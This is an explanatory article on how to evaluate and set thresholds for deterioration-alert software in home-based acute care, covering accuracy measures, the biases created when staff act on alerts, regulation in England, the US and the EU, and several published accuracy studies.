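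Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the virtual ward example, suppose the software makes one decision per patient per day. It is right on 8,993 of 10,000 patient-days, an accuracy of 90%, although 95% of its alerts are false. Software that never sent an alert would be 99.3% accurate.

AUC avoids this problem because it compares deteriorating patients with stable ones regardless of how many there are of each. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict how many false alerts staff will receive. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues illustrate this in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (2015), using two invented scores on a hospital ward where patients deteriorate on 2% of patient-days.

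| | Red score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 85% | 70% |
| PPV | 11% | 30% |
| Alerts per 100 patients per day | 16 | 6 |

Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the blue score because its alerts are more manageable. But the red score catches more deteriorations, with somewhat more than 30 extra false alerts for each additional one it catches. Neither the AUC nor the PPV is enough to choose between the scores. A service that considers a miss as bad as 100 false alerts should choose the red score, if it has the staff to handle the alerts.

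*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but its PPV was low and it sent many alerts.

### What the other measures add

The PPV is the probability that an alert is correct. Its inverse is the number of patients staff must assess to find one who is deteriorating. Because PPV changes with the base rate, it is a fair comparison of two systems only when both are tested on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* compares the sensitivity of several scores at fixed PPVs. NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 71% at a PPV of 5%, but only 28% at a PPV of 10%. The International Early Warning Score was the most sensitive at a PPV of 5%, and the original NEWS was the most sensitive at 10%, so the ranking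 depended on how many false alerts were acceptable.

**Alert burden** measures how much work the alerts create, but the figure depends on how it is averaged. P-WIN's 0.21 alerts per patient-day is the average of the rates for each admission, so a two-day stay counts as much as a two-month one. Multiplying 0.21 by the number of patients on the unit may therefore not give the total number of alerts per day.

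**Lead time** shows whether there is time to respond, but can mislead when alerts are frequent. P-WIN's median lead time was 15 hours, measured from the earliest alert in the 24 hours before the event. By this method, a device that sent an alert every 12 hours regardless of the patient's condition would have a median lead time of about 18 hours. Tweedy and colleagues warn that lead time should be read with alert frequency and PPV.

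**Calibration** is the match between predicted and actual risk. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no patient could then reach an alert threshold of 5%. P-WIN overestimated risk when its predicted probabilities were high and underestimated it when they were low. Tweedy and colleagues consider this acceptable because they chose the threshold from the alerts it produced in past data. A service that derives its threshold from a cost ratio needs well-calibrated probabilities.

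**Net benefit** counts true alerts and subtracts false ones, weighted by how harmful a false alert is relative to a missed case. It can show that a model with a good AUC adds little. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of cancer to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. They used data on 894 women with ovarian tumours, 49% of them malignant. The AUC was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.44, but extensive surgery for every woman would have scored 0.43. The model spared 296 women unnecessary extensive surgery but missed 20 cancers. The 10% threshold treats one missed cancer as being as harmful as nine unnecessary operations, so the missed cancers offset most of the benefit of the avoided surgery.

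The highest possible net benefit equals the base rate, so even perfect software would score only 0.07 on the virtual ward. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this unintuitive, but notes that it keeps the value of a true positive fixed when the base rate changes. Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate so that the maximum is 1. The virtual ward's score of 0.051 then becomes 0.73, which is easier to read but no longer shows how many patients benefit.

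### The debate over which measures to report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, journal version 2025) assesses 32 measures against two conditions. A measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, 14 meet one, and only the F1 score meets neither.

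Their ovarian data show why the first condition matters. Cancer was 23% more common than the ADNEX model predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, more women exceeded the 10% threshold, which meant more cancers caught and more unnecessary operations. Accuracy and F1 got worse. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally, although the 10% threshold assumes that the missed cancer is nine times as bad.

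The main dispute is over whether AUC, also called AUROC, is misleading when events are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that it can be, because even a large number of false positives is then a small share of all the patients without the event. It recommends the precision–recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since its purpose is to measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, not the consequences of errors. They object that the precision–recall curve ignores patients who correctly get no alert and that the area under it has no clear interpretation.

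Neither side thinks a high AUC shows that software is useful. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and the distribution of predicted risks for patients with and without the event. Romero-Brufau and colleagues would report sensitivity with the PPV, the number of patients to assess, or the alert rate. A home monitoring service needs measures from both lists, because it needs the alert rate to decide how many nurses to employ and net benefit to judge whether the alerts are worth having. It also needs lead time, which is on neither list, because a monitoring system keeps making new predictions, whereas ADNEX makes one before an operation.

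### When acting on an alert changes the count

All these measures compare alerts with what later happened to the patient, but staff who respond to an alert can change that outcome. This creates two biases that work in opposite directions.

Successful treatment can make a true alert look false, as in the earlier example of a nurse who adjusts a patient's drugs. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model with this problem a "victim of its own success".

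An alert can also cause the admission used to judge whether it was correct. A nurse sees a high risk score, can't rule out a problem by phone and sends the patient to hospital. If the study defines deterioration as admission, the alert counts as correct even if the patient was well.

The table applies both biases to the 1,000 virtual ward stays, with invented effects.

| What acting on alerts does | Alert, then admission | Alert, no admission | Admission without alert | Sensitivity | PPV |
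|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 93 | 14 | 80% | 38% |
| Prevents 28 admissions | 28 | 121 | 14 | 67% | 19% |
| Causes 28 needless admissions | 84 | 65 | 14 | 86% | 56% |
| Both | 56 | 93 | 14 | 80% | 38% |

A system whose alerts help patients looks worse than one whose alerts make no difference, and a system whose alerts harm patients looks best. When alerts help some patients and harm others, the records are identical to those of a system that nobody responds to.

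Evidence of these biases in real data is mostly indirect. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) compared two predictors of death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin, which is low in patients who are bleeding, was no better than chance, while age was much better. They attribute this to bleeding and anaemia being treated effectively, whereas age cannot be treated. Haemoglobin may be a weak predictor for other reasons too, but the example shows that software chosen for its accuracy on past records may favour patients whom nobody can help.

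On the second bias, *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes a hospital that added automatic alerts for its rapid response team. Afterwards, a larger share of intensive care admissions came through the team, but the rate of unplanned admissions did not change. The alerts apparently changed how patients reached intensive care more than how many did. Anyone counting admissions that followed an alert would still have credited the system with many of them.

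Changes in the AUC can also mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple case with one treatment and one yes-or-no risk factor. If nobody had the treatment before and high-risk patients now get it, a fall in the AUC means the treatment helped and a rise means it did harm. A service that switched off its software because the AUC had fallen might therefore be stopping something that helped patients.

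### PRESAGE CARE: 66 alerts in 792 visits

PRESAGE CARE is a French system for older people who receive home care. An aide answers 25 yes-or-no questions on a phone, and a machine-learning model alerts a coordinating nurse if it predicts an emergency department visit within 7 or 14 days. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System* (Havreng-Théry, Fouchard and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 people monitored this way in Brittany with 60 controls who had the usual home care. The monitored group had 792 recorded visits.

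| | Hospitalisation followed | No hospitalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, acted on | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Alert, not acted on | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| No alert | 4 | 722 | 726 |

Alerts preceded 11 of the 15 hospitalisations, so the sensitivity is **73%**. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 92%. Hospitalisation followed 11 of the 66 alerts, so the PPV is **17%**.

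Both figures treat the 20 people who stayed out of hospital after someone acted on an alert as false alerts. If all 20 would otherwise have gone into hospital, there were 31 true alerts, the sensitivity was 89% and the PPV was 47%. A middle estimate assumes that 22% of them would have gone in without help, the same rate as among people whose alerts led to no action. That gives a sensitivity of 79% and a PPV of 22%. But the nurses chose which alerts to act on without a fixed protocol, so one group may have been more ill than the other.

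The one hospitalisation that followed an acted-on alert could reflect the opposite bias. If a doctor visited because of the alert and sent a patient to hospital who could have stayed at home, only 10 alerts were true, and the sensitivity would fall to 71% and the PPV to 15%. The PPV for these 792 visits could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 47%.

Havreng-Théry and colleagues conclude that acting on alerts significantly reduces hospitalisation. In the text they compare 1 of 21 people with 10 of 11 (91%), but their table gives the second figure as 10 of 45 (22%). Only the table's figures add up to 66 alerts. They report P < 0.001, but Fisher's exact test on the table's figures gives a P value of about 0.15, so the difference could be due to chance.

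The comparison with the control group isn't conclusive either. Over the year, 16.7% of the monitored group and 23.3% of the controls had an emergency hospitalisation, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.37). The researchers did not assign people to groups at random. Monitored people had to give written consent, while controls only had to be informed, so the monitored group may have been more willing to accept help. At least one author is affiliated with PRESAGE, which makes the system. Costs over the year were €64,300 for the monitored group, excluding the price of the system, and €108,641 for the controls. This difference was also not significant.

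### Silent running and randomisation

In silent running, the software records its alerts but doesn't show them to staff. The alerts then can't prevent or cause an admission, which removes both biases. Tweedy and colleagues tested P-WIN this way, so its low PPV of 4% per alert can't be the result of doctors treating children in response to its alerts.

Existing care can still affect the results. Staff in the Philadelphia unit also met every 12 hours to identify children at high risk. They identified the child beforehand in only 23% of deteriorations, compared with 73% for P-WIN. But staff could treat the children they identified, and any deterioration they prevented would not have been counted, which may explain part of P-WIN's lead.

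Silent running also can't show whether staff would respond to the alerts or tire of them, or whether a response would help. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials found no clear guidelines and large differences in the measures used.

To find out whether alerts help, researchers can randomise patients or whole services to have alerts or not, then compare everyone's outcomes without having to decide which alerts were true. Prevented admissions lower the admission rate in the group with alerts, and needless ones raise it. Comparing a service before and after it introduces the software is cheaper, but any other change in care during that time can distort the result.

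Alerts can change what staff do without helping patients. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials in which hospital alerts for sudden kidney injury changed treatment, but patients did no better overall. At the non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts. Counting every change of treatment as a success would have made these alerts look useful.

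Researchers can combine the two methods by running the software silently in the control group. That group shows how accurate the alerts are when nobody acts on them, and the difference between the groups shows what acting on them achieves. In the PRESAGE CARE study, the controls had no questionnaires, so nobody knows which of their 22 emergency hospitalisations the software would have predicted. Such trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that they can take several years, by which time the software may need recalibrating and testing again.

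## Protocols, guidance and law: how thresholds are set in practice

NHS England and Medicare both expect services that treat patients at home to watch for deterioration, but neither tells them which readings should trigger an alert. Software makers, hospitals and individual clinicians choose the thresholds. They often use a simple rule, such as a standard cut-off or a limit on the number of alerts, instead of first judging how bad a missed deterioration is relative to a false alert. Each rule still implies such a judgement, and a service can sometimes work it out from counts of true and false alerts.

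### Standard cut-offs

A standard cut-off, such as the hospital triggers for NEWS2, applies the same limit to every patient. Scott and colleagues note that NHS England requires hospitals and ambulance services to use NEWS2 and recommends it elsewhere. In their data on virtual ward admissions in Bristol, the patient's total score reached 5 at some point in 32% of admissions, which in hospital would trigger an urgent assessment. It reached 7 in 9% of admissions, which would trigger an emergency assessment. Only 7% of admissions ended with the patient going into hospital.

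The patients' first scores give a rough idea of how to weigh a missed deterioration against a false alert. About 5% of the 600 admissions with the lowest first scores ended in hospital, compared with 8% of those that began at 3 or 4 and 13% of those that began at 7 or more. Alerting on these groups would produce about 18, 12 and 7 false alerts for each true one. If failing to alert is worse than 18 false alerts, the ward should contact everyone. If it is less bad than 7, the ward should contact no one on the basis of the score. The choice of cut-off matters only if the answer lies between those two figures, and the lower figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven patients who went into hospital.

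The same cut-off can also produce very different numbers of alerts depending on how often the software applies it. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues, 2023) covers patients on Dutch surgical wards where nurses calculated a similar score at least three times a day. A score of 3 meant calling a doctor, and a score of 5 meant calling the rapid response team. The researchers then applied the score to wearable-sensor data that staff had not seen.

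| Measurements | Cut-off | Complications preceded by an alarm | Alarms per patient per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' own | Best result at any cut-off | 40% | Up to 0.6 |
| Sensors, hourly averages | 5 | 67% | 1.2 |
| Sensors, hourly averages | 3 | 80% | 2 |

With hourly averages, there were about five or six false alarms for each true one. When the researchers calculated the score every minute, alarms reached 70 per patient per day. A cut-off that works when a nurse takes readings by hand may therefore be unusable with a chest patch, even though the patients and the score are the same.

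### Limits for one patient

NHS England's *A guide to setting up technology-enabled virtual wards* describes software that alerts staff when a patient "moves outside agreed parameters". The Bristol wards work this way. A clinician can take account of what is normal for the patient when setting the limits. Someone with chronic lung disease whose oxygen saturation is usually 90% would set off alerts all day if the limit were 92%, so the clinician might lower it to 87%. For a patient who lives alone and tends to play down symptoms, the clinician might choose a stricter limit than usual.

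The implied weight of a missed deterioration relative to a false alert then differs between patients. This is appropriate under decision theory when the harm from each error also differs between them. But the weight may also vary because some clinicians are more cautious than others. A service would have to compare alerts with outcomes across many patients to find out which error its limits tend to produce.

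Some limits unintentionally make missed deterioration more likely in particular groups. NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service in England, warns that some oximeters overestimate oxygen saturation in people with black or brown skin. If a device reads three percentage points too high, a limit of 92% produces no alert until the patient's true saturation has fallen to 89%.

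Software can also learn a patient's limits from earlier readings, as in the fever alarm that went off hours before nurses noticed a change. For wearable devices that monitor patients continuously, NICE recommends alerts based on trends "to increase specificity", that is, to send fewer false alerts.

The trade-off between false alerts and missed deteriorations depends on how far a reading must be from the patient's baseline to trigger an alert. Suppose a stable patient measures five vital signs three times a day, and each is normally distributed around its average. Alerting at two standard deviations from the average would produce about 0.7 false alerts a day. Alerting at three would produce one every 25 days, but would miss more deteriorations. Real home readings include more extreme values than a normal distribution, so false alerts would probably be more common.

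A personal baseline has two further problems on a virtual ward. The median stay in Bristol was 10 days, so three days of learning would take up nearly a third of it. The patient is also ill on arrival, so the software may treat the illness as normal, and a slow decline can shift the baseline.

Measuring patients against their own baseline does not necessarily reduce alerts. In 29% of the Bristol admissions with enough readings to compare, the patient's NEWS2 score rose at least three points above its first value. Alerting on that rise would flag almost as many admissions as alerting on a total score of 5, though not necessarily the same ones.

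### Fixing the sensitivity or the workload

The developers of P-WIN, the model for children's intensive care, chose a threshold that had caught 80% of deteriorations in records from 2021 and 2022. This approach limits missed deteriorations and accepts however many false alerts result. The limit may not hold with new patients. When Tweedy and colleagues ran the model live in 2026, it caught 73% of deteriorations.

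It also sent about 24 false alerts for every true one, so the alerts are worth having only if failing to send a true alert is at least as bad as sending 24 false ones. As in the heart failure example, that ratio is an average across all the alerts, and the ratio needed to justify this exact threshold is higher.

The same target sensitivity implies a different judgement in each population about how much worse a missed deterioration is than a false alert. If deterioration becomes half as common and the model ranks patients as well as before, the same threshold produces half as many true alerts and about as many false ones. Keeping the target then implies that a missed deterioration is about twice as bad, relative to a false alert, as it was before, although the harm has not changed.

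A service can instead fix the number of alerts. TriageHF, the heart failure score, comes close to this because its developers set the high-risk cut-off just beyond the top 10% of scores. On a virtual ward with 100 patients, a nurse with time for ten calls a day might ring the ten patients with the highest scores. If 15 patients are deteriorating that day, at least five get no call, and if only two are, at least eight of the calls are unnecessary.

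The limit therefore implies a low cost ratio when many patients are ill and a high one when few are. This is reasonable if the nurse's time is fixed, because a false alert does more harm on a busy day. But local services also decide how many nurses to have, and NHS England expects them to make that decision using evidence-based tools, professional judgement and comparison with similar services. A ward that reaches its limit every day may need another nurse more than a stricter threshold.

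### Waiting before an alert and pausing after one

A persistence rule sends an alert only if a reading stays abnormal for a set time. The Copenhagen system waited an hour after a mild drop in oxygen but only a minute after a severe one. The rule removed most of the alerts, but it delays every true alert by the length of the wait and misses intermittent drops shorter than the wait.

The waits before an alert are shorter when oxygen falls further, which reflects a judgement that a missed alert is worse at lower oxygen levels. To express that judgement as a ratio of the harm from a missed alert to the harm from a false one, a service would need to know how many true and false alerts each extra minute of waiting removes. Waiting also requires frequent readings. If a patient takes three sets a day, a second abnormal one could be eight hours away, so a nurse has to ask the patient to repeat the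 measurement instead.

Tweedy and colleagues made P-WIN pause for 12 hours after each alert to limit alarm fatigue. This assumes that a second alert soon after the first would add little. That assumption is sound if someone has examined the child and is keeping watch, but weaker if a nurse dismissed the first alert and the child then got worse.

The published sensitivity does not reflect this risk, because a child who deteriorates ten hours after an alert counts as detected even if staff dismissed the alert and the pause blocked any later warning. On an English virtual ward, the same pause could start with an alert at 8pm, as the day staff leave, and last until they return at 8am.

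van Rossum and colleagues avoided repeats in another way. They counted an alarm only when a patient's score rose past the cut-off, so a patient whose score then stayed the same caused no more alarms. One who recovered and became worse again caused a new one. This rule protects better against a second crisis, but a score that hovers around the cut-off can set off alarms repeatedly.

### Who chooses, and what they publish

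The Royal College of Physicians chose NEWS2's hospital triggers, and the researchers who developed P-WIN chose its threshold and pause. On English virtual wards, thresholds are largely a local choice. In *Virtual wards enabled by technology*, NHS England tells services to decide which measurements they need and how often, then write a specification for suppliers. It provides a model specification that services may alter. A service can therefore ask for alert limits that its own staff can change. Otherwise, it may have to rely on the supplier to change them.

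Published studies vary in how much they report about alert thresholds. Tweedy and colleagues give the target, the pause, the reason for the pause and the resulting error rates. Scott and colleagues tested how well NEWS2 predicted hospital admission, but did not test the individually agreed limits that produced alerts in Bristol. A service that wanted to copy those limits could not learn from the study how many deteriorations they miss.

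NICE allows the health service to use virtual ward platforms for acute respiratory infections while researchers collect more evidence, and it has asked for that evidence to include the number of false-positive and false-negative alerts. The number of alerts was among the main influences on cost, but NICE found no studies that compared one platform with another. A service choosing between two products therefore has little basis for judging which has the better balance between false alerts and missed deterioration.

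### What health services require

The table compares the core requirements in NHS England's framework with the conditions in the 2024 hospital-at-home application form from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

| | English virtual wards | American hospital at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurements** | At least daily, with rare exceptions | At least two sets of vital signs a day |
| **Routine review** | Team discusses every patient daily | Doctor or advanced practitioner examines every patient daily, remotely if appropriate |
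| **Urgent contact** | Support at all hours, with local arrangements overnight | Immediate audio link to a nurse or doctor at all hours |
| **Emergency help at the home** | No set time | Within 30 minutes |
| **Alert thresholds** | None set | None set |

The American rules are stricter about response times, but an American hospital could meet them without any alert software. Nurses can take the vital signs on two visits a day, and the ordinary emergency service can provide the 30-minute response. For hospitals that do monitor patients remotely, pandemic-era guidance on the website of CAPC, an American palliative care organisation, recommends following "existing hospital policies and standards of care". Following this advice would tend to lead hospitals to use thresholds designed for wards, where patients are more closely watched and help is nearer.

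Neither set of requirements limits how long an alert may wait before someone opens it. NHS England instead requires local operating procedures for monitoring and escalation, and staff training in how to follow them.

Patients also have a part in escalation. NHS England's *Guidance note* on respiratory infections calls for a personal escalation plan that the patient keeps at home, with instructions on whom to ring by day and by night. A patient who rings in time can make up for a missed alert, so the alert adds less benefit. The plan protects patients less if they become confused or fall asleep while their oxygen is dropping.

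The data that services must report give little information about the balance between false alerts and missed deterioration. American hospitals report unexpected deaths, transfers back to hospital and the number of patients they treat. A hospital that lowers its alert threshold may report more transfers, and one that raises it may report more deaths. But neither figure includes false alerts that end with a phone call, the most common problem caused by a low threshold. The national data set described in NHS England's *Virtual Wards* (2026) covers capacity, use and the flow of patients through services.

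### Medical device and AI law

In the United States, software that sends deterioration alerts generally counts as a medical device. The law exempts some tools for health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which ones. To be exempt, a tool must let the professional review the basis for its recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The current version of this guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026. Two of its examples closely match home monitoring. One is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts a professional to signs of deterioration. The other uses daily readings, for example from a wearable, to predict hospital admission for heart failure. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, treats both as devices, partly because they support urgent decisions.

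The FDA reasons that a professional with little time cannot check a recommendation properly and may rely on it too much. They can then follow a false alert, or do nothing because no alert came. Relying on the absence of an alert makes a missed deterioration worse than the threshold formula assumes, because without the software the nurse might have phoned the patient anyway.

Whether the FDA enforces its device rules depends partly on how far ahead the software predicts. The agency does not intend to enforce them on a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from ordinary clinical information, but it does if the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency has still not defined when a decision is "time critical".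 The heart failure example gives no time limit, which suggests that software predicting admissions a week or two ahead could also be regulated.

The guidance sets no minimum sensitivity, maximum number of false alerts or ratio between the two. It recommends that exempt software come with a plain description of its validation results. But alert software is usually not exempt, and other rules cover the requirements for devices.

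NHS England advises that remote monitoring platforms are likely to be medical devices, depending on their clinical use, and so must comply with the UK Medical Device Regulations. Suppliers must also meet a national standard for managing clinical risk. The hospital trust needs a clinical safety officer, a qualified clinician who signs off the system's safety case. The safety case is a sensible place to record why a service chose a threshold and how many deteriorations it expects to miss. NHS England's listed requirements do not include a particular balance between false alerts and missed deteriorations.

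The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses of AI. Software that tells a nurse which patient at home to phone first may or may not fit that description. It is also high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and their makers to state that level in the instructions, but it does not set how many false alerts are acceptable to avoid one missed deterioration.

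As adopted, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

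## Accuracy studies in acute care at home

Until recently, almost nobody had counted true and false alerts for acutely ill patients at home. When Cheng and colleagues searched the literature in January 2023, only two of the 28 studies they included covered hospital at home, and both were case series available only as abstracts. Larger studies have appeared since, and several describe ways to remove most false alerts. But the systems that gave fewer false alerts often detected fewer deteriorations, or the researchers saw too few deteriorations to tell whether they did.

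### Fixed limits, NEWS and machine learning

*The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compares three kinds of alert, using continuous sensor data from 526 patients whom Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, treated at home. Their median age was 71. The first kind used fixed limits that the clinical teams had set for heart rate and breathing rate, plus an alert for falls. The second used NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2. The third used a machine-learning algorithm to flag unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity. The researchers used the patients' health records to judge which alerts were actionable, meaning that they were accompanied by a change in care.

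The middle three rows of the table convert the published rates to 100 patient-days, or one day on a service with 100 patients.

| | Fixed limits | NEWS | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per patient-hour | 0.132 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| PPV for a change in care | 7.3% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Alerts per 100 patient-days | 317 | 12 | 77 |
| Of these, actionable | 23 | 3 | 14 |
| Of these, false | 294 | 9 | 63 |
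| AUC for a group of safety events | 0.557 | 0.578 | 0.656 |

NEWS had the best PPV and produced 12 alerts a day, but only three were actionable. Switching from NEWS to machine learning adds about 11 actionable alerts and 54 false ones a day, or about five false alerts for each extra actionable one. Switching from machine learning to fixed limits adds nine actionable alerts and 231 false ones, or about 25 for each. On these figures, NEWS is the best choice if failing to send an actionable alert is as bad as three to five false alerts, machine learning if it is as bad as five to 25, and fixed limits if it is worse than 25.

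This calculation may overstate the performance of the fixed limits, because several alerts can mark one event. If each event set off two fixed-limit alerts but only one from the algorithm, the fixed limits' 23 actionable alerts would represent about 12 events, fewer than the algorithm's 14. The fixed limits would then be worse on both measures.

A change in care is also an imperfect sign that an alert was right. The safety events are a stricter test, and none of the three systems predicted them well. A system with an AUC of 0.557 ranked a patient who had such an event above one who didn't only 56% of the time.

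Biofourmis, a company whose monitoring platform uses machine learning, funded the study. The algorithm had the highest AUC, but it was only 0.656. Given one patient who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the algorithm would rank the wrong patient as higher risk about a third of the time.

### Adding duration to severity

Fixed limits produce many alerts partly because continuous sensors catch every brief deviation. Peelen and colleagues report that in their earlier hospital research, continuous monitoring produced seven times as many false alarms as periodic checks. *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* points out that doctors consider both how severe an abnormality is and how long it lasts, but conventional monitors do not take both into account. Its research group had previously found that limits based on NEWS did not consistently predict serious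 events in continuously monitored hospital patients.

The Copenhagen filter, which reduced the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 5, takes duration into account. Sigvardt and colleagues used these rules:

| Sign | Milder deviation | More severe deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen saturation | 92% or less for 60 minutes, or 88% or less for 10 | 85% or less for 5 minutes, or 80% or less for 1 |
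| Fast pulse | 111 or more for 60 minutes | Over 130 for 30 minutes |
| Slow pulse | 30 to 40 for 5 minutes | Under 30 for 1 minute |
| Low systolic pressure | Under 90 for 30 minutes | Under 70 once |
| High systolic pressure | 180 or more for 60 minutes | 220 or more once |
| Fast breathing | 24 or more for 5 minutes | No separate rule |
| Slow breathing | No separate rule | 5 or fewer for 1 minute |

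If the deviation continues, the system repeats the alert after ten minutes.

Most of the alerts that disappeared were for mild deviations. Alerts for a saturation of 92% or less fell from an average of 24 per patient per day to 1, and those for a pulse of 111 or more fell from 9 to 0.1. Alerts for a saturation of 80% or less barely changed, at just under 2 a day, because the reading has to last only one minute to trigger them. The filter therefore worked as intended, but a pulse that stayed at 125 for 50 minutes would not have set off an alert.

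The median also understates the remaining work. A quarter of patients still had 13 or more alerts a day, and another quarter had one or fewer. The averages for the individual signs add up to about nine alerts per patient per day, and the number of nurses a ward needs depends on the average. For 40 patients, the average gives about 350 alerts a day, compared with 200 using the median.

It is much harder to tell whether the filter also removed true alerts. Fourteen patients had a serious event within 30 days, but only three had one during monitoring or within a day of its end. After filtering, these three had 0, 3 and 8 alerts in the 24 hours before the event. Two of the three had at least one alert, a sensitivity of 67% (95% confidence interval 9% to 99%). Even those two may have had alerts by chance, since about three quarters of all patients averaged at least one alert a day after filtering.

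The unfiltered alerts were no better as a warning. The three patients had 17 to 34 of them in the 24 hours before their events, while three quarters of all patients averaged 36 or more a day. However, monitoring may have ended before those 24 hours were over.

Sigvardt and colleagues accept that their study cannot show whether filtering preserves the signs of deterioration. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within ten percentage points would take roughly 35 events. At the rate seen in Copenhagen, that means monitoring more than 1,100 patients.

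Where technical alerts are common, filtering them out is a safer way to reduce the alert burden. Sigvardt and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 100 patients monitored at home generated more than 60,000 alerts. Software resolved 95% of these as technical without involving a clinician, which left about 30 per patient. None of the remaining alerts led to an unnecessary escalation. In Copenhagen, by contrast, removing artefacts made little difference, so nearly all the reduction came from ignoring deviations that may have been real.

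### Why NEWS2 did poorly in Bristol

In the Bristol virtual ward study, Scott and colleagues had NEWS2 scores for 166 virtual ward admissions that ended with the patient going into hospital, far more deteriorations than in the Copenhagen study. The AUC was 0.55 for both the first score (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.60) and the highest score (0.50 to 0.59). The first score was 0 in 31 of the 166 admissions and 7 or more in only seven.

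Nine patients died on the virtual ward, and eight of them had scores:

| NEWS2 score | First score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5–6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 1 |

An alert set at a total score of 5 would have missed six of the eight deaths. Some of these deaths may have been expected, in which case an alert would have changed little, but staff could not have used the scores alone to identify who was close to dying.

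Scott and colleagues suggest caution because few patients went into hospital. The low admission rate widens the confidence intervals but doesn't by itself lower the AUC, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out an AUC of 0.70, the study's minimum for acceptable performance. Something else must explain why a score that works in hospital did so badly at home.

**Missing components** probably weakened the score somewhat but were not the main reason it performed poorly. The researchers had no data on patients' consciousness, extra oxygen or which oxygen scale applied, so they assumed that everyone was alert, breathing ordinary air and on the standard scale. A newly confused patient could therefore score far too low, and one with chronic lung disease too high. However, the monitoring software had calculated its own scores for 982 admissions without these gaps, and these did no better, with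 AUCs of 0.54 for the first score and 0.52 for the highest. Leaving out patients on the respiratory pathway, whom the wrong oxygen scale would affect most, also made little difference.

The scores' difficulty in separating one patient from another has less to do with services choosing stable patients than one might expect. Choosing patients who are stable enough to stay at home could leave too little variation in the scores, but the first scores in Bristol were similar to those in a national audit of acute medical units. In Bristol, 67% of patients scored 0 to 2, compared with 71% in the audit. The clearest difference was in high scores, with 2% of virtual ward patients scoring 7 or more, compared with 7% of hospital patients. Patients with the same score may still differ in ways that the score does not measure, such as whether they are already recovering.

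The time between the score and the outcome is probably more important. A ward nurse uses NEWS2 to decide what to do in the next few hours. The Bristol analysis compares a patient's first score with what happened over a stay of about ten days, during which the patient's condition may have changed completely. Using the highest score creates a different problem. Someone who goes into hospital on the second day may have taken six sets of readings, while someone who completes ten days may have taken 30, and the extra readings would raise the highest scores of patients who stayed well. It would be fairer to test whether today's score predicts an admission tomorrow.

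Hospital admission is also a different outcome from the deaths and intensive care transfers that hospital studies usually count. A person can return to hospital because of a drug reaction or because a carer can no longer cope, and neither necessarily affects the pulse. Cheng and colleagues argue that symptoms usually appear before vital signs change much, so that patients seek help first. If they go to hospital without taking another set of readings, as Scott and colleagues suspect, the recorded score cannot rise.

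Successful treatment at home may have hidden some of the score's value too, because staff in Bristol were already acting on alerts.

The Boston study gives some reason to think that the Bristol result was not unusual. NEWS had an AUC of 0.578 in Boston, although the patients there had continuous monitoring and the outcome was different. Nurses should still pay attention to a score of 7, because patients in Bristol who began with that score were about two and a half times as likely to go into hospital as those who began at 0, but they should not take a low score as reassurance.

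All these figures exclude the 41% of eligible admissions with no digital readings. These patients were older and more often on the frailty pathway, and staff monitored most of them in person. If they returned to hospital at the same rate as the others, even a perfect score could have warned of only 59% of all returns. The true limit is probably lower, because Scott and colleagues report that remotely monitored patients were less likely to be admitted or die than virtual ward patients overall.

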